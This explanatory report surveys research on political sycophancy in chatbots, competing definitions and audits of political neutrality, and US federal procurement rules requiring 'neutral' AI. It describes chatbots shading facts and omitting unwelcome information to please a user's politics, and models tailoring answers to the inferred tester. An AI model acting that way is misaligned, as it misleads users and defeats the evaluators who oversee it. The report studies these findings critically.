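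The models' answers changed most on public safety and the economy. They changed less on corruption, justice and democratic institutions, perhaps because developers put stricter safeguards on those subjects. This doesn't fit well with the American audit, in which elections produced the most hedging, though the two studies used different questions and countries. La Banca reports that the Brazilian answers were not factually wrong but left out facts and opinions that didn't suit the user.

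Lazovich's 2023 paper, *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, reports the same kind of omission. Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 that the user was a Democrat or a Republican and asked it to describe politicians and news outlets, 100 times for each combination. The instructions didn't ask the model to tailor its answers, but its descriptions were generally warmer when the subject was on the user's side. The most negative description of Donald Trump, written for a Democrat, said that the House had impeached him twice. The most positive, written for a Republican, didn't mention impeachment. Lazovich picked these two because they were extreme, so they don't show what the model usually wrote.

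### Whether real users get the same treatment

Real people seldom argue as consistently as a model playing a populist, so Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates "a ceiling rather than a floor". As a check, they examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between real people and earlier versions of ChatGPT. They scored the user's and the chatbot's vocabulary from −1 (all liberal terms, such as "estate tax") to +1 (all conservative terms, such as "death tax"). For each one-point difference in the user's score, the chatbot's score differed by about 0.32 points. They left out requests to argue for a particular side, and the result held when they compared conversations on the same topic. This shows that ChatGPT picked up its users' language, but not that it told them different facts.

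*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, reports a better test, run just before the November 2026 midterms. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states. Each participant asked the same election questions from their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Asking twice let the researchers measure how much the answers varied by chance and subtract that variation. Two AI judges, which were not told whether memory had been on, rated each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

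With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. ChatGPT told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and think the slant came from what the answers emphasized. The effect is small and the results are preliminary, but they are the best evidence so far about ordinary users.

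The simulated users were not necessarily misleading. They argued with the chatbot for many turns, whereas the Princeton participants asked prepared questions and the chatbot could draw only on its memory of earlier conversations. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's and the characters' language grew modestly more alike as conversations went on, and that most of the change occurred with the populist. The two studies are consistent if chatbots give nearly everybody the same answer to a quick question but not in a long argument. Cen, who worked on an MIT study of 16 million election answers, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots could start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation shape what follows. This remedy would limit the influence of memory but not that of a long argument.

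### What agreement does to people

The best-known experiments on sycophancy are about personal quarrels. Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Science* that participants who discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right, were less willing to make amends, and wanted to use that chatbot more. One possible reason, according to a preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), is that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often. Sycophantic answers about politics might likewise mention the other party less often, but these experiments didn't test that.

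*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. The topics included gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, according to PsyPost. Chatbots that the researchers had told to be agreeable left people with more extreme and more confident views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that study.

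An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests that ordinary sycophancy may do less harm than people fear. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

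This seems to be because even a flattering chatbot passes on useful information. On questions with a correct answer, participants became more accurate, and people with opposite leanings converged more when the chatbot stated more facts. A version instructed to be more flattering weakened the convergence but didn't leave people further apart than having no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, so companies may have little to gain from making chatbots more sycophantic than they already are. These findings may not apply to party politics, because a leaning on an investment is different from party loyalty. People may correct for flattery about money but not notice it when the subject is an election.

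Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. By their own account, respondents were almost three times less likely to doubt their beliefs after conversations with AI than after using social media. Yet 77% wanted AI to offer more alternative viewpoints and corrections. The article also describes experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel in which 1,035 Americans discussed a strongly held political position with a chatbot that disagreed with them. When the chatbot also listened, paraphrased and asked questions, people's views became less extreme and they felt less hostile towards the other side.

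### Reddit after ChatGPT's release

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on a whole community. They collected 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit, and scored each comment by how much its vocabulary resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. They compared the change after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with the change over the same period a year earlier.

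After the release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. The average shift would have moved the median author into the most extreme 30% on their own side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile. The researchers attribute the political shift to sycophancy, because comments that looked AI-assisted echoed the post they were answering more than other comments did, and people on Reddit mostly reply to their own side.

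The evidence that ChatGPT caused this pattern is weak. The researchers had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they relied on timing and on software that estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a comment. That software gave the average comment a 28.6% chance of being human, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed, so it must have mistaken much human writing for AI. Wang and colleagues argue that random errors average out over millions of comments, but errors that depend on a comment's length or style would not. The midterm elections are another possible explanation, since they fell in November 2022 and not in November 2021, though the researchers ran several checks and think this is unlikely. Even if they are right, a comment's vocabulary is little evidence of which facts its author believes.

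### A formal model of political advice

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, by the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026), uses a mathematical model to show when an agreeable adviser would distort beliefs. In the model, the AI knows more than the user about a fact that matters to the user's choice, such as whether a tariff saved jobs. The user has a prior belief about that fact and prefers one answer for political reasons. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

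A much simpler calculation than theirs illustrates the logic. Let s be the truth on a scale from 0 to 100, w the value the user would like to be true, and λ the weight the AI puts on pleasing the user. If the AI picks the message m that minimizes (m − s)² + λ(m − w)², it will report:

m = (s + λw) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the truth is 40 and λ is 0.25. The AI tells a user who hopes for 80 that the answer is 48, and tells a user who hopes for 20 that it is 36. If both believe it, their beliefs end up 12 points apart. Egorov and Sonin call users who know about the tilt sophisticated. These users can subtract the predictable part, which would bring both back to roughly 40. They still learn less than they would from a frank adviser, because the message changes less than the truth does. If the truth rose from 40 to 50, the message would rise by only 8 points, and a user who is at all unsure how much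 the AI is shading its answers would find that smaller change harder to detect.

One of the model's results goes against the usual idea of an echo chamber. The distortion matters most when users' preferences and prior beliefs diverge, and less when they coincide. In the simple version, let μ be the value the user expects. If users' expectations are right on average, the average tilt is:

λ(w − μ) / (1 + λ)

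This is zero for a user who hopes for 80 and expects 80, because the truth is usually welcome and the AI has nothing to soften. It is 8 points for a user who hopes for 80 but expects 40. The person most at risk is therefore someone who would like the tariff to have worked but suspects it didn't, since the AI can talk them out of a justified doubt.

Bisbee and colleagues found the strongest pandering among the most extreme characters, whose preferences and beliefs seem to coincide. The two findings are easier to reconcile if committed partisans are often wrong. A user who hopes for 80 and expects 80 when the truth is 40 is still told 48. But agreeing with someone who is already convinced may change their beliefs very little, so frequent agreement in an audit needn't mean a large effect. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice, so less-informed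 people may be the least likely to get an accurate answer, even though they need it most.

### Why a test from a blank account can miss this

Many tests of political neutrality put questions to a chatbot from a new account with no history. Suppose a tester uses such an account to ask how confident the chatbot is that the 2020 election was secure, and it answers 95 out of 100. It tells conservative users 88 and liberal users 99. The tester passes the chatbot because 95 is a sensible answer, and misses the 11-point gap between what it tells the two groups. Asking more questions from the new account wouldn't reveal the gap, because the chatbot would still have no user history to tailor its answers to.

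Testing a chatbot from a blank account may not even show how it treats users it knows nothing about. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three standard political questionnaires to six leading models and found that the results partly reflect sycophancy towards whoever the model infers is running the test. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the models' liberal bias shrank when Törnberg and Schimmel told them the user was conservative. Some of the left-leaning tilt that these questionnaires find may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to the kind of person they infer is testing them.

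Testers can detect tailoring by asking the same question from accounts with different histories, as the Princeton researchers did. Egorov and Sonin propose separately varying what users say they want and what they say they believe. In their model, this shows how closely an AI's answers follow the truth, even on questions where the tester cannot change the truth to see whether the answer changes.

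## How political neutrality is defined and measured

Researchers have no agreed standard for judging whether a chatbot's answers are politically neutral. Anthropic acknowledged this when it published its own test, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). This matters in practice because the White House has required "ideologically neutral" AI from federal contractors since July 2025, and the same answer can pass under one definition and fail under another.

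### Silence, equal space, equal treatment and expertise

By the simplest definition, a neutral chatbot refuses to take sides. It can decline a political question or answer a different one. For example, if a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, it might reply only that the schools serve children aged 5 to 18. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a refusal is easy to understand but can do harm, for instance when members of a minority want to know their rights. A chatbot is also biased if it refuses one side's questions more often than the other's, even if no single refusal is biased. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts a refusal without good reason as a form of political bias.

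Training a chatbot instead to answer political questions without changing anybody's mind would work badly, as Stray (2025) explains in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds. If a developer measured how conversations shift people's voting intentions and trained the model to reduce that shift to zero, the model would learn to hide those reasons or lie about them.

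Another definition requires equal space for each side's case. This suits questions about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, but it can make a weak view look as good as a strong one. Hall recalls in *AI's Political Architecture* that in February 2024 Google's Gemini was asked whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm. It answered that both were bad and that people had to decide for themselves, an answer Google quickly fixed.

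Anthropic tests whether a model treats mirrored requests alike, meaning requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For example, one user might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another for an essay against it. The chatbot fails if it writes one of them a persuasive essay and the other a list of caveats. This definition works for writing tasks, where giving both sides equal space makes little sense because each user asked for only one. However, two equally poor essays would also pass, and it's not at all clear that a chatbot should help equally with a true claim and a false one.

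A chatbot could also follow expert consensus, as Dan Williams expects. Expert consensus can settle whether the climate is warming, but not whether to tax carbon. Economists can estimate what a tax would do, but they have no special authority on how much people today should give up for future generations. Hall proposes that chatbots state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and set out the trade-offs when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values. He concedes that telling these cases apart is "enormously difficult".

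### Maximum equal approval

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, proposes asking the people on each side. Let p_L(a) be the share of the left who say that an answer a fairly includes their view, and p_R(a) the share of the right who say so. In its strict form, Stray's rule of maximum equal approval is:

choose the answer a that maximizes p, where p_L(a) = p_R(a) = p

In the following invented example, a chatbot has three possible answers to a question about gun control.

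| Invented answer | Approved by the left | Approved by the right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| B | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| C | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

Strict equality selects C, although both sides prefer B, so the rule needs some tolerance. If it allows a gap of up to 5 points and then picks the answer with the highest approval from the less satisfied side, it selects B. Surveys are also too imprecise for strict equality. With 100 people on each side, the standard error of the gap for answer B would be about 7 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

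*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem differently. Its method first discards any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. Answer B does better than answer C with both sides, so C is discarded. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. Of these, the method chooses B, which has the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

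In theory, measuring imbalance by the difference between the two approval scores, by their ratio, or by the lower score alone gives the same result. If answers can vary smoothly and some favour each side, exactly one answer on the frontier has equal approval from both sides, and all three measures select it. With only a few answers to choose from, the measures can disagree. For example, an answer with 80% and 55% approval has a higher minimum than one with 50% and 58%, but also a larger gap.

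Stray and colleagues justify the rule by comparison with a mediator, who needs neutrality to keep the trust of both sides in a conflict. They want a source of information that opposing groups all trust, so the rule counts the two sides equally, whatever their size. If 70% of people support a policy and 30% oppose it, each opponent's approval carries about 2.3 times as much weight as each supporter's.

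Critics of formal equality object that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that the smaller group is often the less powerful one, so equal treatment tends to help it. They add that the sides often disagree about who has the power. The first point doesn't apply when the smaller group is rich.

Measuring neutrality also requires deciding which sides to include. Stray and colleagues suggest including any like-minded group above a certain size. With room for four positions, for example, any such group that made up a quarter of the population would qualify. This criterion ignores the merit of a group's ideas, so a sufficiently popular conspiracy theory would qualify too. Stray and colleagues accept some exceptions, such as incitement to violence.

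### A question of fact that one side gets wrong

Suppose a state's murder rate rose last year from 5 to 6 per 100,000 people, but most of the governor's supporters believe it fell. A user asks a chatbot what happened.

| Definition | What it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take sides | No answer | Nothing false, but the user learns nothing |
| Equal space | A paragraph for each belief | Misleading |
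| Mirrored requests | Equal help for users who want evidence of a rise and of a fall | One user is misled |
| Expert consensus | "It rose from 5 to 6" | Accurate |
| Maximum equal approval | Whichever answer pleases the two sides most equally | Depends on the raters |

Suppose 85% of the governor's opponents and 35% of the supporters approve of the accurate answer, while 60% of opponents and 58% of supporters approve of a vague answer that describes the trend as disputed. Neither answer has higher approval from both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the vague one wins because the gap between the two sides is smaller. A chatbot that gave the vague answer would be neutral by this definition but would leave the user misinformed.

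Stray and colleagues test only questions of values. They expect that on questions of fact, people would also give misleading arguments lower ratings, which would make the chosen answer more accurate, but they leave this for future research. Crowdsourced fact-checking offers some support for this expectation, since partisan motives seem to help there. But people who rate chatbots' answers might favour their own party, as respondents did in the surveys by Prior and colleagues.

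One solution is to require accuracy first and apply the equal approval test only to accurate answers. That would rule out the vague answer about the murder rate. But it would also bring back the problem with expert consensus, because someone must decide which answers are accurate, and people who distrust whoever decides have little reason to trust the chatbot.

### Why exact neutrality may be impossible

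Jillian Fisher led the earlier experiment on slanted chatbots and city budgets. She and her colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible, partly because neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. They add that a position halfway between left and right is still the position of a political group, moderates, and that doing nothing favours whoever is already stronger. They also argue that no one can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's effects are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden.

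Fisher and colleagues also describe technical obstacles to neutrality. People with their own biases write the training text and judge the model's answers. Language models also choose words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average could still lean one way in a particular conversation.

These arguments rule out a chatbot with no values at all, but they are weaker against more modest goals, such as treating supporters and opponents of a carbon tax alike. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. They also draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

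| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Unhelpful |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related information instead | Can confuse or frustrate users |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers, and weak views can look credible |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
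| One chatbot | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks | Ignores individual needs |
| One chatbot | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's politics | Can reinforce users' biases |
| One chatbot | System transparency | Documenting the chatbot's leanings | Leaves the leanings in place |
| All chatbots | Neutrality through diversity | Offering chatbots with many different leanings | Contradictory answers and possible misinformation |

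Some of these approximations are incompatible. For example, reflective neutrality requires tailoring answers to the user, which uniform neutrality rules out. Neutrality through diversity would produce something like the market in partisan chatbots that DiResta fears. A company therefore promises very little by calling its product "approximately neutral" unless it says which approximation it means.

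The right approximation of neutrality can also depend on the question. Fisher and colleagues assumed that a chatbot should answer directly about voting procedures and universal human rights, refuse harmful requests, and give several views on contested policies, and they tested older models against that standard. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side on 20.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on human rights, where it gave several views 68.8% of the time instead of simply endorsing the right. GPT-4o matched the researchers' preferred responses most closely overall, but it also graded the responses, and human checks on a small sample showed only 75% agreement with its grades.

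### How Americans rate chatbots' answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford ran the largest study of perceived slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans which way the answers leaned (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). In total, 10,007 people gave 180,126 ratings, comparing the models' answers head to head without knowing which model wrote them (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

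People saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, which seemed the least. The models of xAI, which makes Grok, seemed the second most slanted. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

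For example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the death penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable. Its answer didn't mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter crime, and people rated it as left-leaning.

Telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted and of higher quality. Hall reports that in a later run, with models available in late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers highest. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell a neutral chatbot. But Hall told Harrison that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that some people might see merely stating facts as bias. Neutral answers can also favour the status quo.

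Stray and colleagues instead tested whether people on each side of an issue approve of the answer. They collected 200 questions from Reddit about 20 contested issues. Some questions were neutral and others were politically or emotionally charged. Five models gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing where it came from.

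| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

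*Average ratings across 20 issues, from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).*

Grok's default answers resemble answer C in the invented example. The two sides liked them about equally but usually liked another answer better. They were on the frontier for only 5% of issues, while the balanced answer was on it for 85% and was best by the equal-approval rule for 60%. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

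On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer written from its own perspective. Fairness ratings fell by at most 2%. But approval fell much more on some issues, including by 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving money away from the police. One participant rejected the balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". The small average drop is also weaker evidence about the market than it looks, because participants rated single answers and never chose between a balanced chatbot and one that agreed with them.

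### What newspapers, companies and researchers have measured

The Washington Post tested six models in mid-2026 and classified the arguments in their answers as left-leaning or right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these figures:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
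| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Grok gave the most, including one on transgender rights that matched Musk's public position. The Decoder takes this as a sign that somebody adjusted Grok on at least some topics, which is plausible but unproven.

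Most surprisingly, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, despite its conservative branding. But Dukić and colleagues rated most of its answers about antisemitism, misogyny and migrants as high-risk. These findings can both be right, because instructions to deny the Holocaust don't necessarily change what a model writes about healthcare or taxes. A chatbot can be extreme on the subjects its maker cares about and conventional on others.

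The Post's method may have exaggerated one-sidedness. The Post tested the models through their developer interfaces and limited answers to 30 words, according to a summary of Schaul. A model that would normally give each side three paragraphs has to leave a lot out of 30 words. The limit can't fully explain the one-sidedness, because it applied to Gemini too. The Decoder also warns that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so including them would not necessarily make an answer better.

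OpenAI's own evaluation, published in October 2025, gives a much more favourable picture of its models. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
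- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as models of objectivity still scored above zero. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

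OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show any sign of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also left out web search, so it doesn't measure bias in the choice of sources.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The test also measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses. Anthropic released the method so others could repeat it and has kept a section on political even-handedness in its later model reports.

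During the 2024 presidential campaign, MIT researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). The models avoided predicting the winner directly, but their answers to questions about exit polls implied which candidate's voters they treated as more typical of the electorate. Refusing one question therefore didn't prevent a lean from appearing in the answer to another.

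### Why the rankings disagree

Grok's results vary more than any other chatbot's.

| Test | Version | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant, published May 2025 (Harrison) | xAI's models combined | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Perceived slant, late summer 2025 (Hall) | Then current | Most left-leaning of the major models |
| Mirrored requests, 2025 (Anthropic) | Grok 4 | About as even-handed as Claude and Gemini |
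| Approval, 2026 (Stray and colleagues) | Grok 4.1 | Almost equal approval from both sides |
| Arguments given, 2026 (The Decoder) | Grok 4.3 | Only left-leaning arguments in 40% of answers, but the most right-leaning answers |

Part of the explanation is that average lean and one-sidedness are different properties. A chatbot that argued only for the left on ten issues and only for the right on another ten would have an average lean of zero, even though every answer was one-sided. Something like this happened with Grok in the study by Stray and colleagues. Liberals liked its answers better on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives liked them better on deportation and transgender athletes. Averaging hides such differences, just as it hides factual belief gaps with opposite signs. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also concludes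 that a single left-right scale is not enough.

A chatbot's measured neutrality also depends on the questions it is asked. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall avoided leading questions, while OpenAI and Stray et al. included charged ones and both found that models handled these less well. A chatbot could rank high when a political science student asks about immigration but much lower when an angry voter does.

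The answer format also affects what an audit finds. Many older audits used political quizzes that make a model agree or disagree with each statement. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) point out that these quizzes force a model to pick a side even when it would normally avoid the question. They let models respond freely to 105 statements and recorded refusals separately. The ordinary models they tested, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama, often avoided the question instead of showing a clear bias. Both models are weak by current standards, but the problem with forced answers still applies.

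Another reason is that people and language models judge answers differently. Hall says that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of Americans who read the same text, and he objects to companies grading themselves with their own models. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognized 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content, which would be a serious weakness in a grader.

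Replacing one AI grader with another can also change the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Using human raters avoids self-grading, but Hall told Harrison that surveys on this scale cost too much to run regularly, and that AI can't yet predict people's ratings accurately.

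Finally, the tests cover different versions at different times, mostly through developer interfaces and without the user history that could lead a chatbot to tailor its answers. Brookings found that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to change noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Results can go out of date quickly even if nobody deliberately changes the chatbot. In the MIT study, after Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and associated Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers can't say that the news caused these shifts. One of them, Chara Podimata, wants similar studies to accompany every US election.

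## Government rules that require neutral or balanced answers

A neutrality requirement is a rule that a chatbot must not favour a political side in its answers. The main US federal one, Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, covers the chatbots that agencies buy. The government already writes this requirement into contracts, although researchers disagree about how to measure political neutrality.

### The case for such rules

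Supporters of these rules argue that software used by federal agencies should not take a side, because taxpayers of every party pay for it. For example, a benefits office's chatbot might explain a tax credit to applicants and add that such credits discourage work. Applicants who disagree would have helped pay for the chatbot, and they could not go to a different benefits office.

Supporters also object to a few companies biasing what the public knows. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) argues that AI will shape how Americans learn and get information, and that built-in ideology makes AI answers less accurate and less trusted. It cites one major model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, and another that answered that a user should not "misgender" somebody even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

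Neither example comes from government work, and two anecdotes can't show how often models go wrong. The supporters have better evidence in the ratings of perceived slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected.

### The broadcasting precedent

The best-known American balance rule is the fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out in 1949. It required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views on them a reasonable chance to be heard. Stations didn't have to give each side equal time, and they could balance one programme with another.

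The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC*. A Pennsylvania radio station had refused free reply time to a journalist attacked on one of its programmes. The justices reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the government could make licence holders share them.

The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987. Audiences had far more channels by then, and the commission concluded that the rule discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects, because they could avoid having to air opposing views by skipping those subjects. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law that year, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

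Chatbots don't use scarce broadcast frequencies, though only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Supporters of a balance rule for consumer chatbots would have to argue that having so few companies is a comparable shortage, which is difficult when users can switch chatbots in seconds. The FCC's worry that a balance rule encourages silence applies more directly, since a chatbot can avoid complaints about its politics by refusing to answer.

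### Executive Order 14319

President Trump's order avoids the question of scarcity because the government acts as a customer. The text in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) says that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how privately sold AI models work. The order therefore doesn't apply to ChatGPT on a voter's phone, to Grok on X or to Gab's Arya. Agencies, however, may buy only language models whose developers followed two principles:

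- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where good information is missing or conflicting.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, except where the user's own prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

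The exception at the end changes the rule considerably. A vendor whose system prompt tells a chatbot to favour free-market arguments breaks the rule if it hides the prompt, but has a good case that it complies if it publishes the prompt on a page that every user can easily open. The chatbot may also argue for socialism if a user asks it to.

For deliberate slant, then, the principle is partly a disclosure requirement, a rule that users or buyers must be told about a chatbot's leanings or instructions. The order itself directs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments" by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

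A default lean that nobody intended falls outside the ban on intentional judgments. To treat it as a violation, an agency would have to argue that the model nevertheless "manipulates" its responses.

### What vendors must hand over

Russell Vought, who directs the budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies in memorandum M-26-04 of December 11, 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

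- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more information depending on how it plans to use the model, and Vought notes that chatbots serving the public may call for it. This information includes system prompts, content filters, bias test results, and any changes a reseller made. Agencies can also ask about training done abroad and changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. They should avoid demanding a model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces.

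An agency can thus buy a chatbot without asking to see its system prompt, although that is an obvious place to put a deliberate slant. Even if the agency does ask, the vendor discloses the prompt to a contracting office, so a clerk who uses the chatbot every day might never see it. The exception in the order, however, depends on what the end user can see.

The memo required agencies to immediately include the principles in all new solicitations for language models, and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Those policies must give staff a way to report violations. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

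To make the rule enforceable, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. They can then terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay the cost of removing the system. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise, while the order has no end date.

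Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) described the guidance as closer to the government's usual handling of high-risk contracts than to the politically charged order behind it. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a legal commentary, treats the guidance mainly as a set of transparency rules. That description is fair, but individual agencies could write stricter contracts.

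### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on May 8, 2026, gives its contracting officers a clause to insert when AI is a predominant part of a purchase. The clause doesn't yet cover the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories.

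Under the clause, the contractor must ensure that the system's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This goes beyond the order in two ways. The clause covers the answers themselves, so answers that lean politically by default can breach it even if nobody intended the lean. It also allows an exception only when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, so a contractor would not comply just by publishing a slanted system prompt.

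Contractors must test for bias, using paired prompts similar to Anthropic's mirrored requests where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. If a contractor fails to fix a problem within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

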